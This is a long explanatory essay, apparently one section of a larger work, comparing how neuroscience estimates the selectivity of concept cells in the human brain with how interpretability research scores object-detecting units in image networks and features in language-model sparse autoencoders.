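Collins and Jin had a theoretical reason to expect two populations. A brain must store what it knows about each thing, and this takes so many neurons that one grandmother cell per thing would add little. Suppose someone knows 5,000 people and stores 10,000 bits about each one in synapses, the connections between neurons. At roughly one bit per synapse, that takes 50 million synapses. A neuron has about 10,000 synapses, so the brain needs 5,000 neurons for storage however it represents the people. This calculation is a reply to the common objection that grandmother cells waste neurons because N of them can represent only N things, while N on-off cells in a distributed code can form 2^N patterns.

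The result depends on how much information is stored about each person. With 1,000 bits per person, 500 neurons would be enough for storage, and 5,000 grandmother cells would add substantially to the number of neurons needed.

The objection does hold for the cells that supply the input. They must be able to represent any face, even one the person has never seen, and only a distributed code can do that. By the paper's estimate, 300 neurons could distinguish about 10^30 faces. A brain with grandmother cells would therefore also need cells that respond much more broadly.

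A 1988 model by Baum, Moody and Wilczek shows how the two kinds could work together. In the version that Collins and Jin describe, each person activates 50 of 1,000 input cells, and a memory cell has connections from the 50 that one person activates. An unrelated person activates only 2.5 of those 50 on average, while a glimpse that provides a quarter of the right person's features activates 12 or 13. If the memory cell fires whenever at least eight are active, it responds to partial information about its person and to almost no one else. Critics had held that only distributed memories could fill in missing information in this way.

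This argument makes a mixture of broadly and narrowly selective cells plausible even before looking at the recordings. It doesn't show that the narrowly selective cells in the recordings are grandmother cells, since other arrangements would also produce a mixture.

### A worked example from the hippocampus

The 2006 fit used three numbers to set three unknowns, so it was bound to match them and did not test the model. Magyar and Collins tested the model on recordings that Mormann and colleagues published in 2008, which show how many units responded to no pictures, to one, to two, and so on. Sessions had 97 pictures on average, and the recordings included 1,194 units from the hippocampus. The simplest version of the model treats each unit as a single cell.

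They tried three models and, for each, chose the values that made the observed counts most probable. The table compares those counts with what each model predicts from the rounded values published.

| Pictures a cell responded to | Observed cells | All cells at 0.26% | 21% of cells at 1.3%, the rest at zero | 6% of cells at 2.6%, 94% at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
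| 1 | 113 | 236 | 90 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 57 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 |

With a single population, the model predicts twice as many cells with one response as the recordings contained, and almost none with four or more. Adding a population of cells that never respond accounts for the many cells with no responses. But the model then predicts too few cells with one response and too many with two, so some of the nearly silent cells must respond occasionally.

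In the model with two active populations, 6 percent of the cells, or 72, respond to 2.6 percent of pictures. The chance that such a cell responds exactly once is 97 × 0.026 × 0.974^96, or about 20 percent, which gives 14 cells. The other 1,122 cells each have a 9 percent chance of responding exactly once, which gives 99 more. Their sum matches the observed 113. (The paper's abstract gives the split as 7 and 93 percent, its table of results as 6 and 94.)

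Magyar and Collins measured the fit by squaring the difference between the observed and expected numbers for each count from one to five responses, dividing each square by the expected number, and adding the results. If a model is right, this total should be close to five minus the number of fitted values. The single-population model scored 510, when a correct model would score about 4. Adding silent cells reduced the score to 20, compared with about 3 for a correct model. The model with two active populations scored 2.3, compared with about 2.

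### How the bias depends on the number of pictures

Under this fit, 66 of the 72 less selective cells respond to at least one of the 97 pictures, but only 104 of the 1,122 highly selective cells do. The less selective cells make up 6 percent of the population but 39 percent of the responding cells, and about nine in ten of the cells that respond to two or more pictures. As a result, the responding cells look far less selective than the population as a whole. They respond to 1.8 percent of the pictures on average, compared with 0.26 percent for all cells.

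A smaller set of pictures makes the bias worse.

| Different pictures shown | Less selective cells that respond | Highly selective cells that respond | Less selective share of responding cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 | 22 | 57% |
| 97 | 66 | 104 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 72 | 710 | 9% |

Collins and Jin used this effect to explain why earlier studies had found only distributed codes. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee had shown monkeys 20 faces and analysed 14 cells that responded. The 2006 fit predicts that about 15 percent of the responding cells in such an experiment, or two of the 14, should look like grandmother cells, and Abbott and colleagues had reported two.

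Collins and Jin attached no significance to the exact match, and it disappears with the newer data. With the hippocampal values from 2014, the highly selective share at 20 pictures is 43 percent, which predicts six such cells among the 14. If that were the true share, two or fewer would turn up only about 2 percent of the time. The comparison is also loose because the monkey study used a different definition of selectivity, and its cells probably came from the temporal visual cortex, not the hippocampus as the 2006 paper reports. Even without the match, 14 responding cells reveal little about the cells that did not respond.

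Recordings with many more pictures would provide a stronger test. The 2006 model predicts that 500 pictures of different things would reveal two separate groups of cells, one whose cells each respond to about 20 pictures and one whose cells each respond to a single picture. The ImageNet sets in the recent human studies cover too few categories to reveal these two groups.

### How far the two-population model holds

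The model fits two of the four brain areas well. The last column of the table gives the same measure of fit as above, where a value near 2 is normal.

| Area | Share of less selective cells | Their response fraction | Response fraction of the other cells | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 6% | 2.6% | 0.10% | 2.3 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 5% | 3.2% | 0.05% | 3.7 |
| Amygdala | 5% | 3.8% | 0.07% | 14.3 |
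| Parahippocampal cortex | 12% | 5.1% | 0.06% | 20 |

In the parahippocampal cortex, eight cells responded to nine or more pictures, while the model predicts about two such cells. The less selective cells there evidently vary too much for one value to describe them. Magyar and Collins accept that this area needs a different or more general model. A single-population model would not help, since its misfit there was 250.

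Even where the fit is good, the figure of 0.1 percent is only an average. Suppose that half of the highly selective cells in the hippocampus respond to 0.2 percent of pictures and the other half never respond. The expected numbers of cells with one, two and three responses would then be 104, 27 and 16, about as close to the observed 113, 30 and 17 as the original fit. The data show that most cells respond to far less than a few percent of pictures, but they can't distinguish a uniform population from a mixture of occasional responders and cells that would respond to one thing in a million.

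Which cells fall into each population may also depend on the pictures. Magyar and Collins suggest that if experimenters played tunes instead of showing celebrities, some highly selective cells might respond often and some less selective ones might fall silent. The 6 percent would then be the cells concerned with the topics the experimenters happened to choose, not a separate type of cell. Magyar and Collins expect the overall split to look similar for other familiar topics, because the hippocampus handles memories of every kind, but they had no data from a second class of stimuli.

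The results also depend on how a response is defined. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, a later study of 25 patients, used 100 pictures of everyday objects and an established response threshold. Of its 4,917 units, 785 (16 percent) responded to at least one picture, in line with the 13 percent in the four areas above. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* classified 45 percent of hippocampal units as selective, but it used about six images and required only that a unit respond significantly more strongly to one of them than to the others. A mixture fitted to such counts would give very different populations.

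Correcting for units that mix several cells strengthens the conclusion. If a unit contains two cells that each respond to a small fraction a of pictures, the unit responds to 1 − (1 − a)², or nearly 2a, so it looks about half as selective as its cells. Magyar and Collins assumed that 34 percent of units were single cells and the rest pairs. With this correction, the response fraction of the highly selective cells in the hippocampus fell from 0.1 to 0.06 percent, and the share of less selective cells fell from 6 to 4 percent. Some units contain more than two cells, and accounting for them would push both numbers lower.

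One result fits neither kind of model. In the sessions that Waydo and colleagues analysed, 4.1 percent of pictures drove two or more units. Collins and Jin show that if units respond independently, this share should be about half the square of the share of pictures that drove at least one unit, whatever the mix of response fractions. The predicted share here is half of (16.4/88)², or 1.7 percent. They offer two explanations for the difference. One is that the number of units per session ranged from 18 to 74, and large sessions contribute disproportionately to such coincidences. The other is that some neighbouring cells may fire together, in which case the recordings contain fewer independent tests than were assumed in calculating the published margins of error.

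### The dispute over graded responses

All these estimates treat a cell as either responding or not. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls and his colleagues instead use a cell's full range of firing rates. Their measure, the ratio of firing rates described in the previous section, gives far higher values. In *Cortical coding*, Rolls reports an average of 65 percent for 14 cells in the monkey temporal cortex, or 33 percent after subtracting each cell's firing rate when there is nothing to see. For monkey hippocampal cells that respond to the place the animal is looking at, the average was 34 percent. He concludes that these areas use a distributed code and finds no evidence of grandmother cells.

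Rolls argues that weaker responses also carry information. Identifying one of 20 faces takes 4.3 bits. One temporal cortex cell provided 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5 bits about the three faces that drove it most strongly, and smaller amounts about the others. Firing below its usual rate also helped to identify the face. A yes-or-no threshold discards the information in these weaker responses.

Magyar and Collins reply that the measure can miss the strong responses entirely. Suppose that a cell responds strongly to a very small share of things and weakly, at varying rates, to everything else. As that share shrinks, the measure approaches

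1 / (1 + (Δr₀/r₀)²),

where r₀ is the average of the weak rates and Δr₀ their standard deviation. Nothing about the strong responses remains in the formula. If the standard deviation is 1.4 times the average, the measure is 34 percent. Now let the cell fire at ten times its average weak rate to one thing in a thousand. The measure moves only to 33 percent, although the response fraction is 0.1 percent and a threshold could pick out the strong responses.

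The reply depends on a clear gap between strong and weak responses. The results of Rey and colleagues suggest that the human recordings have one. In the temporal cortex, a few faces drive the cells strongly, more drive them moderately, and many drive them weakly, with no obvious place for a threshold. Each measure may therefore suit the cells it was used on. The stimuli also differ. The monkey hippocampal cells were tested on 64 locations around the walls of one room, while the patients saw about a hundred separate people and things.

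Rolls gives another reason to doubt that recordings miss most highly selective cells. Cortical neurons fire occasionally without any stimulus, so researchers can usually detect a cell first and then look for something that drives it. His group has done this with a wide range of images and has never found a cell that responded to just one. But he also reports that at least ten times as many temporal cortex cells failed to respond to the 68 pictures as responded, so he says the true value must be much lower than 33 percent. These counts mean that at most one cell in 11, or about 9 percent, responded. The hippocampal fit of Magyar and Collins predicts 11 percent for 68 pictures. The agreement is only rough because the areas and species differ, but it indicates that most of the monkey cells also responded to almost nothing the monkeys saw.

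### Why 0.1 percent is too high for one concept per cell

Although they find most cells to be very selective, Magyar and Collins reject the simplest grandmother-cell reading of their own result. Suppose that a person has T concepts in memory, that each cell represents c of them, and that a picture activates m of them at about the same time. As long as both c and m are small compared with T, the chance that a picture drives a given cell is about

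response fraction = m × c / T.

A strict grandmother cell has c = 1, and in the simplest version a picture activates only one concept, so m = 1. The response fraction is then 1/T. Even for someone with just 10,000 concepts, this is 0.01 percent, a tenth of the measured value.

Magyar and Collins think the true number of concepts is far higher. An adult knows tens of thousands of words, people can remember thousands of pictures seen in one day, and memories of individual events also count as concepts. With a million concepts and a response fraction of 0.06 percent, m × c is 600. Each cell might represent 600 concepts, a picture might activate 600 concepts at once, or each cell might represent 20 concepts while a picture activates 30.

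Undetected silent cells lower the response fraction by a factor K, which changes the answer. Magyar and Collins put K at up to about 10, which is more cautious than the 2006 figure of 30. The table shows m × c for a response fraction of 0.06 percent.

| Concepts in memory | No missed cells | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 60 | 20 |

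The strict reading requires a value of 1. Values below 1 would mean that many cells represent nothing the person knows. With 10,000 concepts, the strict reading requires a K of only 6. With 100,000 it requires 60, which is twice the 2006 estimate. With a million it requires 600, which is several times the number of cells within range of an electrode, so silent cells cannot make the strict reading work in that case.

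A cell could still represent just one concept if each picture activates many concepts. A photograph of Jennifer Aniston might bring to mind a particular episode of *Friends*, and a cell representing that episode would also respond to Lisa Kudrow. Magyar and Collins compare this to a search engine, which returns many items for one query although the user opens only one. Newer recordings offer limited evidence on such cells. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, patients saw pictures together with different questions, and only 50 neurons responded to a specific combination of picture and question. Most of the neurons that carried information about the pictures or the questions did so separately. Cells for single episodes should respond to combinations, so the scarcity of neurons that do counts against this explanation, although a question asked in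 a laboratory provides much less context than an evening spent watching television.

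## The view that interpretability research overcounts selective units

Missed-cell bias makes highly selective cells look rarer than they are. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells in brains, argues that research on artificial networks has the opposite problem, inflation. He, Ella Gale and others at the University of Bristol argue that common scores make network units look more concept-specific than they are, and that many reported "object detectors" detect objects poorly. This inflation can occur even when researchers examine thousands of units and show each one hundreds of thousands of images.

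### Four ways to score a unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied the main scores to the same units in convolutional networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier. In the formulas below, A is a class of images, such as butterflies.

The strictest score comes from Bowers and his colleagues, who used it in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014):

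localist selectivity = (lowest activation for any image in A) − (highest activation for any other image).

If the result is above zero, every image in A activates the unit more strongly than any image outside A does. A single odd image can push the result below zero.

Precision considers only the N images that activate the unit most strongly:

precision = (number of top N images that belong to A) / N.

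In 2015, Zhou and colleagues asked people to describe the 60 images that activated each unit most. They called a unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of its images fitted one description. Gale and colleagues approximated this method using the dataset's class labels instead of people's descriptions.

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, compares averages. If μ_A is the unit's average activation for images in A and μ_other its average for all other images, then

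class-conditional selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other).

A score of 0.9 means that the average for the class is 19 times the average for everything else.

The last method, like the test of the Jennifer Aniston unit, uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Here the hit rate is the share of images in A that activate the unit above a chosen threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Gale and colleagues tried every threshold and kept the highest value.

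Suppose that 90 of a unit's top 100 images are butterflies, and that the dataset contains 1,300 butterflies. Precision is 90 percent, but the hit rate, the share of all butterflies that appear in the top 100, is only 7 percent. Precision would be the same whether the other 1,210 butterflies all ranked just below the top 100 or didn't activate the unit at all. The low hit rate doesn't prove that the unit is a poor detector either, because it would be below 8 percent even if all 100 images were butterflies.

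Class-conditional selectivity can mislead when a unit is usually inactive. Suppose a unit's activation is 100 for 10 percent of the 1,300 butterfly images and 0.5 percent of 700,000 other images, and zero for the rest. Its average activation is 10 for butterflies and 0.5 for other images, so its selectivity score is 0.90. Yet the unit is inactive for 90 percent of the butterflies, and fewer than 4 percent of the images that activate it show butterflies. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks to raise a similar score. They suggest that some networks did so by making their units inactive for most images, which would not raise precision.

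### Butterfly units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet, an early image classifier that sorts photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. They used only the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly, which should favour high selectivity, and recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. None of these units had a localist selectivity above zero. A 2019 paper from the same project, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, had reported the same result.

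The other scores differed sharply. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a class-conditional selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The unit with the highest class-conditional selectivity, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11. Many units also scored almost as high for a second class as for their best one. One scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

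Some high-precision units responded to Monarch butterflies. Unit 1199 had 59 butterflies among its top 60 images, so it easily met the 2015 standard for an object detector. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarch butterflies, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. The table shows how the unit's hit and false-alarm rates depend on the threshold, and gives the rates for unit 3290, which had the highest informedness of all the units.

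| Unit | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1199 | Top 60 images | 5% | One image in 720,000 |
| 1199 | Highest informedness (0.82) | 82–94% | At most 12% |
| 3290 | Highest informedness (0.91) | 91–100% | At most 9% |

The ranges follow from the published informedness scores. Gale and colleagues report false-alarm rates above 99 percent for both units, but they define the rate as the share of images above the threshold that are not butterflies. That share is high because only one image in 581 is a Monarch butterfly. At a false-alarm rate of 9 percent, about 65,000 other images exceed the threshold, along with at most 1,241 butterflies. On these numbers, the share for unit 3290 cannot exceed about 98 percent, slightly less than the published figure.

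So an activation above this threshold is poor evidence that an image shows a butterfly, even though the unit separates butterflies from other images fairly well. The conclusion that the best units have a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both is too strong if "false-alarm rate" has its usual meaning.

Better evidence against the butterfly detectors comes from ranking the images by how strongly they activate a unit and counting the butterflies that come before the first image of anything else. For the best unit in the network, this count was 8 percent of all butterflies. One mislabelled photograph could lower this figure, but Gale and colleagues found similarly low values when they allowed 5 percent of the images above the threshold to be errors.

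They tested another popular way to interpret a unit, which is to generate artificial images that activate it as strongly as possible. They showed people 100 such images per unit and asked whether the images had a recognisable object in common. At least 80 percent of participants said yes for 59 percent of the output units, which the network is trained to match to classes, but for fewer than 5 percent of the units in two hidden layers.

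### Bus detectors in newer networks

Because AlexNet dates from 2012, Gale and colleagues also tested 49 units that other researchers had identified as bus detectors in the newer networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Those researchers had used Network Dissection, which compares the area of an image where a unit is active with the area that shows a bus. It divides the number of pixels the two areas share by the total number they cover together, and calls the unit a detector if the result exceeds 0.04, which for two areas of equal size means sharing about 8 percent of their pixels.

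The test set had 300 buses among 100,000 images. The table gives the unit with the highest precision in each network.

| Network and training images | Buses that activate the unit | Other images that activate it | Buses among its top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 99% | 49% | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 98% | 71% | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 100% | 83% | 58 |

None of the 49 units met the 75 percent standard from 2015. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest overlap score had no buses among its top 100 images.

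The false-alarm rates in the table count any activation above zero, so they are higher than they would be at a sensible threshold. The last unit had an average activation of 126 for buses and 22 for other images, so a higher threshold would exclude many false alarms. Buses also made up 58 of the 100 images that activated it most, almost 200 times as many as chance would produce. These units carry a good deal of information about buses, but the term "bus detector" suggests that they separate buses from other images much more cleanly than they do.

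### Fully selective units in memory networks

Gale and colleagues contrast these results with those from the recurrent networks that Bowers and colleagues studied in 2014. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, carrying information from each step to the next. These networks had 200 hidden units and learned to read a list of up to seven short words, then activate the output units for all of them at once.

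Martin (2021) reports in *Selectivity in Neural Networks* that networks trained on seven-word lists from a vocabulary of 30, with heavily overlapping input codes, had units selective for an average of 21 of the words. Each of these units had a localist selectivity above 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. With a vocabulary of 300, the networks had too few units for each word to have its own, and units became selective for letters instead. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on three-word lists had six on average, and those trained on lists of five or seven words had 28.

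Bowers and his colleagues explain this by the "superposition catastrophe", which arises when a network must represent several things at the same time. If four units stand for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom", they can describe one shape without difficulty. But when a triangle and a square appear together, all four units are active, and their activity doesn't show which shape is on top. A unit for each whole item removes the ambiguity. An image classifier handles one image at a time, so it has less need for such units.

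A follow-up by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, supports part of this account. Their networks learned to recall lists of words in order, and units selective for letters appeared only in networks trained on the larger vocabulary. One of these networks had 33 such units, covering 23 of the 30 letters. But networks trained on the smaller vocabulary recalled familiar words without any letter units, so holding several words in memory does not always require them.

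The tasks differ in other ways that could explain the contrast with AlexNet. Every "k" in the word lists has the same input code, while photographs of butterflies vary in pose, light and background. The number of test inputs also matters, because a single exception is enough to rule out localist selectivity, and a few hundred words give far fewer opportunities for an exception than 721,536 photographs.

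Martin, who also worked on the AlexNet study, tried and failed to reproduce the 2014 findings. In his trained networks, no unit scored above 0.5, longer lists did not produce more selective units, and the larger vocabulary produced fewer. This was not an exact replication, because the original training settings did not work in his software and he had to change them. But even untrained networks, whose connections were still random, had about as many selective units as trained ones, and one untrained unit scored 0.498 for a word.

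His untrained networks also show how a small test set inflates selectivity. When he tested them on 30 words, about 28 of the 200 units in each network perfectly separated the words containing one particular letter from the rest. When he used 300 words, almost none did. Each letter occurs in only three of the 30 words, so a unit can separate them perfectly if those three happen to activate it most or least.

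### Brains and image networks

Bowers's two positions are compatible if brains and image classifiers perform different tasks. In a University of Bristol announcement of the 2014 paper, he suggested that the cortex may learn highly selective codes to support short-term memory. Their absence from an image classifier would therefore not be evidence that the brain lacks them.

However, the two positions rest on very different tests. Gale and colleagues rejected AlexNet's units after showing them hundreds of thousands of images, while researchers have usually tested human cells with about a hundred, which leaves far fewer chances to find an exception. Even with so few pictures, some concept cells fail the strict standard, such as the one that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow.

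An exception of this kind barely changes the area under the curve, the score that Quian Quiroga and colleagues used in 2005. If one of the 80 pictures without Aniston had shown Kudrow and had activated the cell as strongly as the seven Aniston pictures did, the score for Aniston would have fallen only from 1.00 to 0.99.

### Units that detect something other than the label

A low score for a class label does not show that a unit is unselective, because the unit may respond to something for which the dataset has no label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the dogs and the cat. It has a hit rate of 100 percent as a dog detector, with a false alarm for the cat, while as an animal detector it has no false alarms but misses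 half of the animals. Only the label "pet" gives a perfect score.

A unit that detects a broad concept such as "pet" therefore produces false alarms, but no misses, when researchers score it against a narrower label. A unit that detects a part or a texture can produce both. For example, a unit that responds to an orange and black wing pattern will miss butterflies with folded wings and respond to other objects with similar markings. Gale and colleagues accept that unit 1199 probably responds to features more common in images of Monarch butterflies than in other images, but they object to calling it a butterfly detector.

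ImageNet's labels make this problem worse because they treat each dog breed as a separate class. If a unit responded equally to 100 breeds, its top 60 images would include only a few of any one breed, and its precision would be below 10 percent. People described the generated images for one AlexNet unit as dogs, and the photograph that activated it most strongly showed a retriever, but its class-conditional selectivity was highest for the class "monitor".

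Researchers can use this defence to explain away any poor result unless they name the alternative concept and test it on new images. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the description until it fits the images that activate the unit. Even when a description fits well, researchers still have to choose how broad a concept to use. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" but polysemantic if the concepts are species.

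### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for scores that measure how well a description fits a unit. Both tests start with a description that fits well. The first makes it too narrow by removing a random half of the inputs it covers. The second makes it too broad by adding as many random inputs as it already covers. A reliable score should drop in both cases. Of the 18 scores they tried on vision and language models, only five clearly passed.

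Precision over a unit's top images failed the second test completely. The paper calls this measure "recall" because it treats the description as a prediction of when the unit is active. If all the top images show dogs, they also all show animals, so "dog" and "animal" get the same score. The difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept failed the first test.

Most failures occurred with rare concepts. If a unit is active for 1,000 of a million inputs, and a description covers those 1,000 and 1,000 others, half of what the description covers is wrong, but its accuracy is still 99.9 percent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of active inputs that the description covers with the share of covered inputs that are active, is 0.67, while a perfect description would score 1. The five measures that passed were F1, correlation, cosine similarity, overlap (the ratio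 that Network Dissection uses) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

The choice of test inputs also matters. Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues drew inputs at random, but failed when half were the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, a common shortcut in research on language models. The same objection applies to the overlap score in Network Dissection, which can rank descriptions well, but a cut-off of 0.04 still admits very poor matches.

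*Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four scores for face selectivity in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. A score based on the ratio of responses classified up to 20 percent of single units as face-selective, while the other three classified at most 3 percent. For kernels, which are groups of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image, a different score classified the largest share as selective, up to 35 percent.

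Lado and Dobs also ranked the kernels by how much switching each one off harmed face recognition. The strongest correlation between this ranking and any of the scores had a magnitude of only 0.29. Yet when they trained a classifier to identify faces from 96 kernels chosen using each score, accuracy was about the same for all four. Information about faces may be spread over so many kernels that the choice matters little. A comparison with 96 randomly chosen kernels would help settle this, but they do not report one.

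### Scores for language models and sparse autoencoders

Research on language models has repeated some of these problems and corrected others. Harada and Hamada, who searched for personality neurons, scored each unit on all 60 questionnaire statements, including those that activated it weakly. This avoids the main fault of measuring precision only on the images that activate a unit most. But a fifth of their statements concerned each trait, far more than in ordinary text. Suppose a unit responds to 90 percent of texts about a trait and 5 percent of other texts. On the questionnaire, 82 percent of the statements that activate it would concern that trait. In a collection where only one text in a thousand concerns the trait, the figure would be 2 percent.

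The choice of importance measure can also change the main finding. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* looked for neurons specific to English or Chinese in 17 language models. With one measure, the Chinese neurons were clearly selective in every model, but in 12 models the English neurons were indistinguishable from unselective ones. With a different measure, the only result that held up was that most models have some language-specific neurons, while which language the neurons were specific to and how selective they were both changed.

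Scores for sparse autoencoders disagree in similar ways. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) chose three of 23 candidate scores to capture different properties of a feature. The three correlate only moderately, at 0.53 to 0.69 on average, and none has a natural cut-off. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested the common shortcut of judging a whole autoencoder by its accuracy, sparsity and number of dead units. The shortcut's correlation with monosemanticity was 0.71 in one part of the features' activation range, but only 0.36 over the whole range.

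A feature can be mislabeled even when several scores agree on it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked features by three scores, which selected largely the same top 100. But most of these features responded to particular words or short phrases common in reasoning texts, and none turned out to represent reasoning itself.

Several recent scores still use only the inputs that activate a feature. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses class purity, the share of those inputs that belong to the most common class. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) checks whether those inputs also activate many of the same other features. This score does not need class labels, so it can detect concepts that nobody has labelled. But a feature that responds to 5 percent of butterflies and nothing else could score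 highly on both.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a way to measure the hit rate without first naming the concept. They gave a language model 15 text excerpts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. To check that the texts were similar enough, they showed people new texts that had not activated the feature. People judged 79 percent of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of real excerpts that did activate it.

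Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable from their activating examples, 82 (about 6 percent) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor hit rates were therefore a much smaller problem than the AlexNet results might suggest. But the comparison favours the autoencoder features, because Tian and colleagues measured each one against its own examples rather than a fixed label such as "Monarch butterfly".

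The researchers also did not test a random sample of features. They excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), and any that often stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened. These exclusions removed 79 percent of the features in the largest autoencoders, which had about a million. The remaining features had an average hit rate of 85 to 87 percent, compared with 92 to 94 percent in autoencoders with about 65,000 features. One known cause of low hit rates is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" responds.

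A description of a feature can have a high hit rate and still be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the test data follows "Hello", the description "responds to Tom" gets a perfect score. When the researchers checked descriptions against features with known text patterns, about half were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. They propose testing features on more near misses, such as "Tom" after other words.

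## The view that full access to a network removes the recording biases

Gale and colleagues could test thousands of units on hundreds of thousands of images, which no neuroscientist could do with brain cells. Anthropic called experiments on networks "much, much easier to run" than experiments on brains when it presented its 2023 work on sparse autoencoders. In a network, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. If missed-cell bias comes from electrodes, short sessions and small picture sets, full access should remove it.

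### From electrodes to full access

| Problem in brain recordings | Situation in an artificial network | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes reach a tiny share of the cells | Researchers can read every neuron | Vanishes |
| Spike sorting merges some cells and misses others | Each neuron has its own activation | Vanishes for neurons, but returns in another form for learned features |
| Silent cells leave no trace | Neurons that never activate stay in the count | The undercount vanishes, but the reason for the silence may remain unknown |
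| Sessions are short, and wires lose cells within hours | Researchers can repeat any test on the same network | Vanishes |
| Patients see about 100 pictures | Researchers can use millions of inputs | Shrinks |

The 993 units recorded in 2005 amount to about one in a million of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, whereas researchers can record every unit in a network. Collins and Jin had to guess that their electrodes missed 29 of every 30 cells, but researchers with full access to a network need no such correction. The same input also produces the same activation in a network every time, so they need to present each stimulus only once, rather than six times as with each patient.

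More inputs help most in detecting rare responses. Suppose a unit responds to one input in a million. The 94 pictures in an average screening session would have a 0.01 percent chance of activating it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens to check which features ever became active in their autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. That many random inputs would almost certainly activate the unit. But if it responded to only one input in 100 million, the chance would be about 10 percent. Neighbouring tokens are also related, so 10 million tokens provide fewer than 10 million independent tests.

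Researchers still choose where and when to read a network. Templeton and colleagues examined only the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly to save computing power and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Harada and Hamada read each neuron at the last token of a questionnaire statement. A neuron that responded to a word in the middle of the statement but was inactive by the end would get a low score. A brain cell that fired only outside the 2005 study's window of 0.3 to 1 second would also have scored low.

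Access also depends on who owns the network. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, and Anthropic did not publish its size, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

Sparse autoencoders also have a counterpart in spike sorting. They separate the concepts in polysemantic neurons, much as spike sorting separates the cells in an electrode signal, and both steps can lose information. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variation in the model's activations unexplained by any feature.

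### Surveys of whole networks

Network Dissection, the method behind the bus detectors, was an early attempt to score every unit. Bau and colleagues published it in 2017 and compared each unit with a list of labelled concepts. Because every unit gets a score, readers can see how many matched none of the concepts. The count of 861 unresponsive units similarly made the later estimates for the human brain possible.

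The closest match to human concept cells came from CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to pair images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". They found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for *Friends* that responds to her. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a separate neuron for each person.

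To estimate how common interpretable neurons are, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 from one layer. They found 76 percent interpretable and 18 percent polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6 percent. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere between 64 and 88 percent. The survey relied on the images and words that activated each neuron most, along with artificial images designed to do so, so some of the 76 percent may respond more weakly to unrelated things.

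The team studied CLIP's Donald Trump neuron much more closely, labelling by hand about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90 percent of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. His associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly. The number of people the neuron responds to therefore depends on the threshold for counting a response, as in the dispute between Rolls and the physicists about brain cells.

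OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* announced a public catalogue of every neuron in one version of CLIP. CLIP can often identify photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that a particular combination of neurons, called a direction, carries this information, so a survey that examines every neuron individually could still miss the concept.

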